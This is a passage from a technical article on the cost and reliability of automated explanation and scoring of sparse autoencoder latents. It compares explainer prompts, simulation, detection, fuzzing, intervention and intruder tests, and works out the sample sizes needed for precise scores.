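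These ratios don't apply to every version of the older prompts. A sixtieth of the 2,338 tokens that Lee and colleagues measured is 39, which leaves almost no room for an instruction and ten snippets. The OpenAI prompt in this test must have been much longer.

The token counts also leave out the embedder, which the author treats as free. Eight kinds of evidence for each of ten examples make about 80 short texts per latent, or 1.3 billion for the whole set. A small embedder can process short texts cheaply, but at that scale the budget should include its cost.

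Explanations made up a tenth of the cost of the run on 540 latents, so making them nine times cheaper would have cut the total by only about 9 percent.

One latent fires on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on slashes in general. Labelling with Neuronpedia's prompt stopped at method 1 and produced "or", which scored 0.45. AIR selected a short stretch of text, and the explainer wrote "coffee or tea, case insensitive", which scored 0.9.

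Another latent fires on big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how long a program takes. This time AIR chose the most active token, so the explainer received only a series of Os and described them as "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty". Neuronpedia's prompt produced the label "O". Both labels scored close to chance. A stronger explainer could use the surrounding text in Neuronpedia's prompt, but AIR's mistake is harder to correct because its explainer never receives that text.

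**Skipping latents.** A variant called `air_filtered` sends the explainer only some of the latents. It leaves out those whose best evidence is the list of promoted or suppressed tokens, because a label about output can't score well under fuzzing. It also leaves out those for which no kind of evidence reaches a minimum score. The author calls this second group obscure, and gives the example of a latent that fires on African history, database documentation, Python code and guides to Venice. The older prompts produced the labels "hashtags" and "concepts related to specific, focused subjects" for it, and both scored near chance.

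The filtered variant had a much higher average score than the other methods, but the comparison is unfair because its average covers only the latents that the filter kept, while the averages for the older prompts cover all 500. A fair test would average every method over the same latents. The filter is useful because it lowers the cost, since a latent that skips the explainer also skips the more expensive scoring. However, it leaves latents with a clear effect on the output unlabelled.

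AIR is one person's experiment, and nobody has formally reviewed it, though the author has published the code. The author tried nine embedders and reported the best result for each version of AIR, which raises the average slightly. AIR beat both older prompts with all nine, so the choice of embedder doesn't explain the whole advantage. With only 20 passages per latent, the score for a single label is rough. The 0.45 for "or", for example, is 9 correct answers out of 20, which is no different from guessing. The most important result for cost is that a very short prompt did no worse than a long one on the same latents with the same explainer.

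### Explainers that make many calls

Some methods use more compute for each explanation. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples to its explanation of a neuron, checked how the neuron responded to them and had GPT-4 revise the explanation. This raised the scores, but it requires more explainer calls and another run of the subject model for each neuron.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes this further for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment". An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar conditions. GPT-4o then refines one explanation per group, in up to five rounds of eight candidates. A separate model based on Llama 3.1 8B scores each candidate by predicting the neuron's activations,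 and the best one goes into the next round.

The refinement raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons in that layer had about five groups each, so refining them takes up to 200 candidates per neuron. This requires at most 25 calls if one call returns all eight candidates of a round, or 200 if each candidate needs its own call.

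At EleutherAI's 2024 price for GPT-4o mini, and with prompts of the same length, 25 calls per unit would add $4,000 per million units, and 200 calls would add $32,000. GPT-4o costs considerably more than the mini version, and these sums exclude the cost of scoring every candidate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the overhead may rule out labelling every neuron in a model, and they studied 200 neurons in each selected layer. For a large dictionary, the method would suit a short list of important latents whose ordinary labels scored badly.

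## Scoring the explanations

Scorers that make more detailed predictions use more tokens. Testing one explanation on 100 passages takes about 4,000 input tokens if a small model compares each whole passage with the explanation, and nearly 500,000 if a language model writes a number for every token. Two of the methods that use fewer tokens agree with human ratings about as well as the token-by-token method. But the usual tests overrate broad explanations, because most of the non-activating passages are unrelated to the explanation.

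### Simulation

In the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt contains instructions, worked examples for other units, the explanation and the passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens in all passages. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the true activations score about 0.

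In the all-at-once version, the prompt lists the passage one token per line, with the word "unknown" where each activation would go. The scorer doesn't write anything. At every position in a prompt, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next, so the program can check how likely the numbers from 0 to 10 were in place of each "unknown". The prediction is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

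```
predicted activation = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + ... + 10 × p(10)
```

If the scorer gives 10 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the prediction is 7.4. A single pass through the model produces predictions for the whole passage.

This requires probabilities for positions inside the prompt, which few companies provide. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the APIs of most widely used models give probabilities for output tokens at best. A group that runs an open model on its own machines can read the probabilities at every position, as Liu and colleagues do with their fine-tuned simulator.

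With a closed model, the scorer has to write its predictions token by token. One method makes a separate call for each token, showing the passage up to that point and asking for one number. The program can still average over the possible numbers if the provider returns their probabilities, but support for this varies. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.2 and some newer models returned server errors when asked for more than one alternative per token. Another method sends the passage once and has the scorer copy it with a number after each token, which takes fewer calls but more output.

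Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate for token-by-token simulation seems to assume one call per passage. They count about 4,970 input tokens and 467 output tokens for each passage. If every token in a 32-token passage had its own call, each call would have only about 155 input tokens, too few for instructions and worked examples. A separate call for each token would therefore cost much more than they estimate.

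### Four cheaper tests on one latent

A latent is zero on almost all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a way to sort passages into activating and non-activating ones. Their prompts for detection and fuzzing share a worked example labelled "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

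**Detection.** The scorer receives the label and five passages. The passages mention, in order, the tight end Rob Gronkowski, the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, videos about recent tragedies, and a tackle and a guard. The correct reply is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The third passage is a 0 even though defensive end is also a football position, so the label in this example is slightly too broad. The scorer doesn't have to say which word activates the latent.

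**Fuzzing.** The passages now have some tokens between double angle brackets, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. "Patriots << tight end>> Rob Gronkowski" is correct. The passage about the defensive end is wrong because "to the" is also marked, and it has nothing to do with football. In its 2024 version, EleutherAI made the wrong examples by marking other tokens at random in activating passages.

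Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to continue text. The program measures how much more probable a passage becomes when the label comes before it, compared with a fixed phrase that fits anything:

```
value of the label = log p(passage | label)
                   − log p(passage | "Various unrelated sentences")
```

The football label should make the sentence about Gronkowski more probable and barely change the probability of the one about Tolkien's months. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the label raises the probability of a random activating passage more than that of a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5. Surprisal scoring needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, as all-at-once simulation does, so it is equally hard to run on a closed model.

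Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. For the football latent, passages about football should come first. The score is again an AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters and found that one with 7 billion didn't score significantly better.

### What each method costs

The table shows the number of tokens needed to test one explanation on 100 passages, based on counts from Paulo and colleagues. The dollar figures are for 100,000 latents and use prices for two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

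| Method | Input tokens | Cacheable share | Output tokens | Cost with Llama | Cost with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 91% | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 83% | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 72% | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 70% | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | not given | none | about $50 with an embedding model | |

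The Claude figures match a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For detection, the calculation is:

```
input       17,000 × $3 / million    = $0.0510
output         240 × $15 / million   = $0.0036
one latent                             $0.0546
100,000 latents                        $5,460
```

At other prices, detection for 100,000 latents costs 1,700 times the input price plus 24 times the output price, both in dollars per million tokens. With a model that charges $1 for input and $5 for output, it would cost $1,820.

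The $31,500 price for all-at-once simulation with Claude is hypothetical because, according to Paulo and colleagues, providers of the best closed models don't return the probabilities this method needs. Simulating activations with Claude would have required the token-by-token method, which costs 40 times as much as detection with the same model.

These dollar figures don't include a discount for caching. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, all-at-once simulation with Llama costs four times as much as detection instead of six, because more of its prompt repeats. Caching saves less on token-by-token simulation with Claude, because output makes up about a third of the cost.

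Embedding scoring is even cheaper on a project's own hardware. At two operations per parameter per token, running the 4,000 tokens for one latent through a model with 400 million parameters takes 3.2 trillion operations. An A100 running at 100 trillion operations per second, the speed assumed earlier for collecting activations, would score 100,000 latents in under an hour, for less than two dollars at the 2024 rate.

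**The scorer model.** For detection and fuzzing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B gave similar scores to the same explanations, but the smaller Llama 8B gave lower ones. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with either of the larger models and 0.70 with Llama 8B. For simulation, the score was 0.33 with Claude and 0.29 with Llama 70B. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the cost of detection with Llama to that of simulation with Claude. On that comparison, token-by-token simulation costs more than 370 times as much as detection.

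Newer small models may be good enough for scoring. *C²R* (2026), which tests a way of training better dictionaries, used GPT-5-mini for detection and reports that the model agreed with human judges 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. GPT-5-mini's scores also correlated with those of the larger GPT-5, at between 0.81 and 0.94 for each training method. The 97.3 percent agreement is less impressive if most of the passages were clearly unrelated to the label.

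### Five passages or a hundred

These costs seem to conflict with EleutherAI's July 2024 announcement that it could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the table's rates, detection alone would cost about $8,800 with Llama and $82,000 with Claude for that many latents.

The difference comes from the number of test passages. EleutherAI's scoring figures cover one call to the scorer, which judges five passages. With Claude, it put the cost per million latents at $3,400 for one explanation each and $2,540 for one scoring call each. For 1.5 million latents, the total is $8,910, close to the announced price.

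Testing on 100 passages takes 20 calls, so scoring costs 20 times as much:

| 1.5 million latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 passages | 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| Detection | $3,810 | $76,200 |
| Total | $8,910 | $81,300 |

For the same number of passages, the $76,200 is within 10 percent of the $82,000 from the later token counts. Scoring's share of the total cost rises from 43 percent to 94 percent.

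Five passages are also far fewer than EleutherAI used in its own experiments, which tested each explanation on 70 passages for detection and another 70 for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues later used 200, half of which activated the latent. Running both methods on 200 passages for 1.5 million latents would cost about $38,000 with Llama, 29 times the announced $1,300.

In 2024, EleutherAI priced simulation with Claude at $96,000 per million latents. That price also covers only five passages. EleutherAI appears to have mistakenly counted 1,598 tokens as output, since its own measurements list them as prompt text and show only 74 output tokens. With this corrected, the price is about $78,000.

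Putting more passages in each call also saves money. In SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing dictionaries, the scorer receives 14 passages together and lists the ones it expects to activate the latent (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025). With instructions and passages as long as those of Paulo and colleagues, such a call would take about 1,300 tokens. Testing 100 passages in groups of 14 would take about 10,000 tokens instead of 17,000, though a scorer may make more mistakes with longer lists.

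SAEBench scores need a different baseline. For each latent, SAEBench selects 10 random passages and 19 activating ones, and shows 15 of them to the explainer. If all 15 are activating, the scorer gets the 10 random passages and the four remaining activating ones. A scorer that always answers "none" would then be right about 71 percent of the time, so a useless explanation could still score 0.7.

### Agreement with human ratings

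Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 explanations on about 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. The four-level scale ran from explanations unrelated to the text to those that describe the activation of the tokens. The table compares each method's scores with these ratings and with simulation scores for a separate set of 800 explanations. The values are rank correlations, which measure how similarly two methods rank the explanations.

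| Method | Agreement with human ratings | Agreement with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With 81 explanations, a correlation of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so fuzzing may not really be better than simulation or detection. The rating scale also favours fuzzing, because the top rating is for explanations that match the active tokens. Still, there is no evidence here that simulation is worth several times the price of fuzzing.

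Surprisal and embedding scores correlate with each other (0.79) much more strongly than with human ratings. Both depend on what a passage is about as a whole, while the human raters also looked at individual tokens. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores for trying out changes quickly or for separating bad explanations from good ones. But embedding scores have a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, so a project that discarded every explanation with a low embedding score would lose many good ones.

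They also recommend using more than one method, since each has its own weaknesses. These four latents of Gemma 2 9B, with shortened labels, have very different scores on two methods:

| Label | High score | Low score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 | The label describes the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the latent. |
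| URLs containing query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 | The scorer recognises a link but can't tell which part of it activates the latent. |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 | The latent fires on "plus", which has little effect on the vector of the whole passage. |
| Words for direction, movement or progression | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 | Most activating passages mention motion, but the scorer picks the wrong words. |

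The first label shows why detection and fuzzing work well together. The latent fires on "is" in "This is needed because", and the scorer accepts that word when fuzzing marks it. Detection doesn't mark any words, and many sentences contain a linking verb, so the scorer can't tell from the label which of them activate the latent.

### Explanations that are too broad

An explanation can score well on all these tests and still match a lot of text that doesn't activate the latent. The tests reveal this mistake only if they include such text, and a random sample rarely contains any.

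*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the explanations of 300 neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote words and phrases that fit each explanation, and the researchers put them into sentences and ran those through the model containing the neurons. On average, a neuron fired on only 64 percent of the text that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only 50 percent of the text on which the neuron fired.

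The simulation scores didn't reflect this because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5 percent with five random passages and about 5 percent with 50, so testing on more random text is an expensive way to find such errors.

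EleutherAI made the detection test harder by taking the non-activating passages from the latents whose decoder directions were most similar to that of the tested latent. Accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance. Poor explanations may not account for the whole drop, because similar latents often fire on the same text and EleutherAI didn't remove passages that also activated the tested latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using only passages where a similar latent fires and the tested one doesn't. A pipeline that has saved its activations can find such passages without running the subject model again, and the harder test need not use more scorer tokens.

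*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines latents that share a label. In a public set of 722 human-labelled latents, 82 percent shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Many of these 101 are in different layers or even different models, so the label may be accurate for all of them. But a user can't tell from a high detection score which of them to look at.

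McCann proposes testing whether the explanation separates a latent from its eight most similar neighbours. For each neighbour, the scorer compares four pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage activates only the latent and the other only the neighbour. McCann estimates that this costs 32 times as much as a detection score, but the estimate seems to compare 32 pairs with a single detection judgement. The pairs contain 64 passages, fewer than the 100 in the cost table. Even if every passage had its own call, with instructions as long as those for detection, the test would use about two and a half times as many tokens as detection.

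Sometimes an explanation describes a clear concept, but the latent fires on only some of the texts that contain it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples for each latent and asked for 10 similar texts. They ran the new texts through the subject model and counted how many activated the latent. The method doesn't use a written explanation, so a poor label can't affect the result.

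One study tested 2,061 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts probably don't explain these failures. When people compared texts that had failed to activate a latent with real activating examples, they rated 79 percent indistinguishable, against 83 percent for other real examples. The study excluded rare latents and those that stopped firing when the researchers shortened their text. Together these made up most of the dictionary, and the share that often fail to fire on new texts could be quite different among them.

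This test takes one call per latent to write the texts, plus a short run of the subject model. It costs much less than detection on 100 passages because it needs no scorer. It would be a useful addition for latents that somebody plans to use as detectors, where a gap means a missed case.

### Clues in the test itself

A scorer could also get the right answers from the way a program builds the test passages. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 Small. The site cuts a 17-token window around each latent's strongest activation, so the strongest token is exactly in the middle of 91 percent of the activating passages. The marks in the non-activating passages are almost never in the middle.

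Chen tried a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked and ignores both the explanation and the text. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

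The language models don't seem to have used the middle-token rule. The rule gives the wrong answer in only 16 passages for each scorer, and the models rarely made the same mistake in those passages. But the result means that a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not enough to show that a scorer used the explanation.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's test data for each neuron lists the five passages with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity on every token in those five had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. A simulator can therefore get much of its score by identifying the active passages, without identifying the active tokens within them.

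A simple check is to rescore some latents with explanations from other latents. If the score barely changes, the scorer isn't using the explanation. Chen ran this check for simulation on ordinary text cut at random points. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so a small model can do useful simulation when the test is fair. Rescoring every latent this way would double the scoring cost, but a few hundred are enough to estimate the baseline.

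### Effects on the output

None of the scores described so far measures a latent's effect on the model's output. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could make the model capitalise the next word or could count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score well in either case.

Intervention scoring tests the effect directly. The program takes 30 passages and cuts each one at the first token on which the latent fires. The subject model continues each passage twice, once normally and once with the latent's activation artificially increased, writing up to eight tokens each time. A scorer then reads both continuations and measures how probable the explanation is after each:

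```
score = average of [ log p(explanation | continuation with the latent increased)
                   − log p(explanation | normal continuation) ]
```

A large enough increase in a latent's activation would make the model repeat the same few words regardless of the passage, and those words would be easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the increase for each latent so that it changes the model's predictions by a fixed amount.

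One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its detection score is 0.6, only slightly better than chance. In the same layer, latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A project that discards every latent with a low fuzzing or detection score will therefore lose some whose effects are easy to describe.

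Intervention scoring is hard to run on a whole dictionary because the subject model has to run separately for each latent. With passages of up to 64 tokens, 30 pairs of continuations take up to 4,320 tokens per latent, or 4.3 billion for a million latents, not counting the tokens needed to find how much to increase each latent. Collecting activations for all the latents together took only 10 million tokens.

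### Intruder detection

When a score is low, it may be hard to tell whether the latent has no clear meaning or the explainer wrote a bad label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the explanation from the test. A judge sees five 32-token passages, four that activate the latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. Random guessing is right 20 percent of the time.

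The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test can measure weak and strong activations separately. The intruder passage activates a different latent. The activating passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has about the same number of marks on random tokens. Those random marks might reveal the intruder if they fall on words that fit no sensible pattern.

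The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for one latent in three and below 30 percent for one in seven.

Language models ranked the latents much as people did. The correlation with the human scores was 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.85, higher than the 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings. But agreement was easier here because people and models did the same task, whereas in the fuzzing comparison people rated explanations on a four-point scale.

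Intruder detection saves the explainer call, which takes about 2,500 tokens per latent with the 40-example prompt. But it can use more tokens than detection, because each call produces one answer instead of five. The researchers ran 50 or 100 trials per latent with a language model. If an intruder prompt is as long as a detection prompt, about 850 tokens, 50 trials use 42,500 tokens, against 17,000 for detection on 100 passages. With 20 trials, the two methods would use about the same number. The cost therefore depends on the number of trials, as in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model in which judging 141 latents cost $28.76.

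This mainly helps with comparing dictionaries, because the choice of explainer and prompt no longer affects the result. A project could also run a few trials on each latent before labelling and skip those that score near chance.

Paulo and Belrose tested a much cheaper version with an embedding model of 22 million parameters. It checks whether activating passages are more similar to each other than to non-activating ones. Its scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, and it was little better than chance at telling weak activations from strong ones. The embedding model mostly responds to the passage as a whole and is unlikely to process the marks around the active tokens correctly.

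Intruder detection can't show whether a label is correct, because it doesn't use labels. A latent with an obvious pattern can still get a bad label, as when a latent for big O notation was labelled "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty". Intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so they can't replace either for a project that publishes labels. They also don't measure a latent's effect on the output, and an intruder from an unrelated latent is as easy to rule out as a random passage is in detection.

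## How many latents and how many examples to score

A few hundred latents, with about ten test passages each, are enough to estimate a dictionary's average score. A reliable score for a single latent takes about a hundred passages. But larger samples don't always help, because some scoring procedures give different results on each run for reasons unrelated to sample size.

### The average score of a dictionary

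Someone comparing two dictionaries needs only the average score of each. An estimate from a random sample can be wrong because the sample contains unusually easy or hard latents, or because the few passages for each latent give it a lucky or unlucky score. With N latents and n scored passages for each, the variance of the estimated average is:

```
variance = B / N  +  E / (N × n)
```

B is the variance in true accuracy between latents. E is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer from the scorer, averaged over latents. Adding latents shrinks both the B and E terms, while adding passages per latent shrinks only the E term. But each extra latent needs an explanation before it can be scored.

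If an explanation costs c_e and a scored passage costs c_s, the total cost is N × (c_e + n × c_s). Multiplying this by the variance removes N:

```
variance × cost = (B + E/n) × (c_e + n × c_s)
                = B × c_e  +  E × c_s  +  n × B × c_s  +  E × c_e / n
```

Only the last two terms depend on n. One rises with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

```
n = √( E/B × c_e/c_s )
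```

Suppose the average accuracy is 0.75 and the standard deviation between latents is 0.12, so B is 0.0144. A single answer about a latent with accuracy p has variance p × (1 − p). Averaged over the latents, this gives E = 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.0144 = 0.173, so E/B is 12. EleutherAI's explanation call used 963 input tokens and detection uses about 170 per passage, so an explanation costs about six times as much as a scored passage. The best n is √(12 × 6) = 8.5, or about nine passages per latent.

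The next table shows five ways to spend the same budget, which is the cost of explaining 100 latents and scoring each on 100 passages.

| Passages per latent | Latents | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,514 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 964 | 0.0071 |
| 9 | 707 | 0.0069 |
| 20 | 408 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.013 |

Scoring five to twenty passages per latent is nearly as good as scoring nine. Ten is convenient because the scorer takes five passages per call. Scoring 100 per latent would cost 3.4 times as much for the same precision.

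The best n depends only moderately on the assumptions. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. This suggests a standard deviation closer to 0.14, which lowers the best n to about seven. A 2,500-token explanation prompt with 40 examples raises it to about thirteen.

A random sample of 500 latents gives the same precision for a dictionary of 16,000 latents as for one of 16 million, because the formula doesn't include dictionary size. With ten passages per latent, the standard error is 0.008. Explaining and scoring that sample costs about $1.50 at one dollar per million input tokens and five dollars per million output tokens.

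### What published samples can detect

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder for several neighbouring layers instead of one per layer. To check that the latents were still interpretable, they labelled and scored 64 random latents from each dictionary, a number kept small because of the cost of labelling. Paulo and colleagues used more than 500 latents to compare prompts, with 200 passages for each. The LessWrong test of the AIR protocol used 500 latents, but only 20 passages for each.

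The table applies the assumptions above to samples of these sizes and to a sample of 250. The last column gives the smallest difference between two dictionaries that can be distinguished from sampling error at the 95 percent level.

| Latents per dictionary | Standard error, 10 passages | Standard error, 100 passages | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
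| 250 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.016 to 0.022 |

A sample of 64 latents could therefore miss a difference of 0.03 between two dictionaries, which is as much as Paulo and colleagues gained by showing the explainer 40 examples instead of ten. Ghilardi and colleagues averaged their scores over layers. For Pythia 160M, the smallest of their three models, this combines 704 latents from 11 single-layer dictionaries, enough to detect a difference of 0.02. Their finding that interpretability differs only marginally is therefore better supported for a whole model than for any one layer.

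A project comparing two explainer prompts can test both on the same latents. Hard latents then lower both averages, and this part of the error cancels in the difference between them. B becomes the variance of the true difference in score between a latent's two labels. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.06, the best n rises to about 24, because most of the remaining error comes from the passages.

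With 500 latents and 200 passages, a difference of 0.007 between two prompts would be detectable if both were tested on the same latents, compared with 0.016 if each had its own. Scoring both labels on the same passages would make even smaller differences detectable. This is why Paulo and colleagues could look for differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between prompts with a sample that couldn't reliably show such differences between dictionaries.

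Scoring more latents makes the average score more precise, but it can still be misleading because a randomised model may score about as well as a trained one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses experiments in which this happened. The money is better spent scoring a second sample of the same size from a dictionary trained on a randomised model. This costs another $1.50 at the rates above, plus the cost of training that dictionary.

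### The score of one latent

The standard error of a single latent's score is √(p × (1 − p) / n), so halving it takes four times as many passages. It doesn't depend on how many other latents are in the sample. The table also gives the expected reliability, B / (B + E/n), which is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between latents rather than from which passages happened to be chosen.

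| Passages | Standard error at an accuracy of 0.75 | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

If each label is scored on five passages, a label with a true accuracy of 0.75 gets a perfect score 24 percent of the time. A worthless label, for which the scorer guesses at random, gets a perfect score 3 percent of the time, so a million worthless labels would get about 31,000 perfect scores.

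The best estimate of a label's true accuracy lies between its measured score and the average for the dictionary:

```
estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)
```

For a label that scores five out of five, this gives 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.25 = 0.82. A label that scores 95 out of 100 has a higher estimate, 0.93. A website that sorts by raw score would put labels like these in the wrong order because they were tested on different numbers of passages. Storing the number of passages beside each score would let users correct the scores.

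The errors above are correct only if every passage is an independent test. Passages from one document are often alike, and a scorer that misreads the label may get all five passages in a call wrong. If the answers within a call have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the score rises by 40 percent, and 100 passages give about the same precision as 71 independent ones. Drawing passages from different documents makes them less alike.

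### Scores that change from one run to the next

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured reliability directly by scoring the same latents repeatedly. They used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Pythia 160M and one of 65,536 for Apertus 8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 latents in each experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

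- the corpus: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw: five random sets of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases, all scored on the same passages

The four scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the scorer rated how clearly each passage expressed the label, and a program checked whether the passages rated as clear also had the strongest activations.

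The researchers summarise the results with the intraclass correlation, which is the reliability from the previous table, estimated from repeated measurements. They treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. A value near zero means a latent's scores on two runs are no more alike than the scores of two different latents. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

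| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affected its simulation or detection score when the test passages stayed the same, but changing the passages made the scores nearly useless for ranking latents. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the scores look more stable than they are, though paraphrases by GPT-4o mini gave similar values for Pythia (0.80 and 0.87).

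The lists of top latents also changed between draws. Two random lists of ten from the 239 Pythia latents in the draw experiment would share 0.4 latents on average. The top tens from two draws shared slightly fewer than that when ranked by simulation score, and about 0.9 when ranked by detection score. For Apertus, neither score produced more overlap than chance. Fuzzing produced the most overlap, with two or three latents in common. When only the wording changed, the top tens by detection score shared nine latents.

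A low correlation between corpora is less worrying, because a latent may really behave differently on different text. For example, the explainer described one Pythia latent as responding to bacterial species on the Pile and to computer viruses on GitHub code. But each corpus in the study had only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of what EleutherAI recommends. On the Pile, only 143 of the 258 Pythia latents that fired had ten activating examples. Some of the difference between corpora must come from this shortage of text.

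Detection used ten activating passages and ten random ones. The other tests seem to have been small too. The draw experiment on Apertus took 3,975 calls for 159 latents and five draws, or five calls per latent per draw, which fits one call for the explanation and one for each of the four scores. The researchers didn't test larger samples, so it is unclear which of these scores would become reliable with more passages.

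### Whether more passages would help

For detection, they probably would. In the draw experiment, a Pythia latent's detection score typically moved by about 0.05 between draws, or one passage in twenty. The correlation was still low because nearly all the latents scored close to 0.6. It implies a standard deviation in true scores of only about 0.02, far below the 0.12 assumed above. With 20 passages, scores also move in steps of 0.05, so many latents tie, and the order within a tie can decide which ones make the top ten.

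If all the noise comes from the choice of passages, the number needed for a reliability of 0.5 is:

```
passages needed = 20 × (1 − r) / r
```

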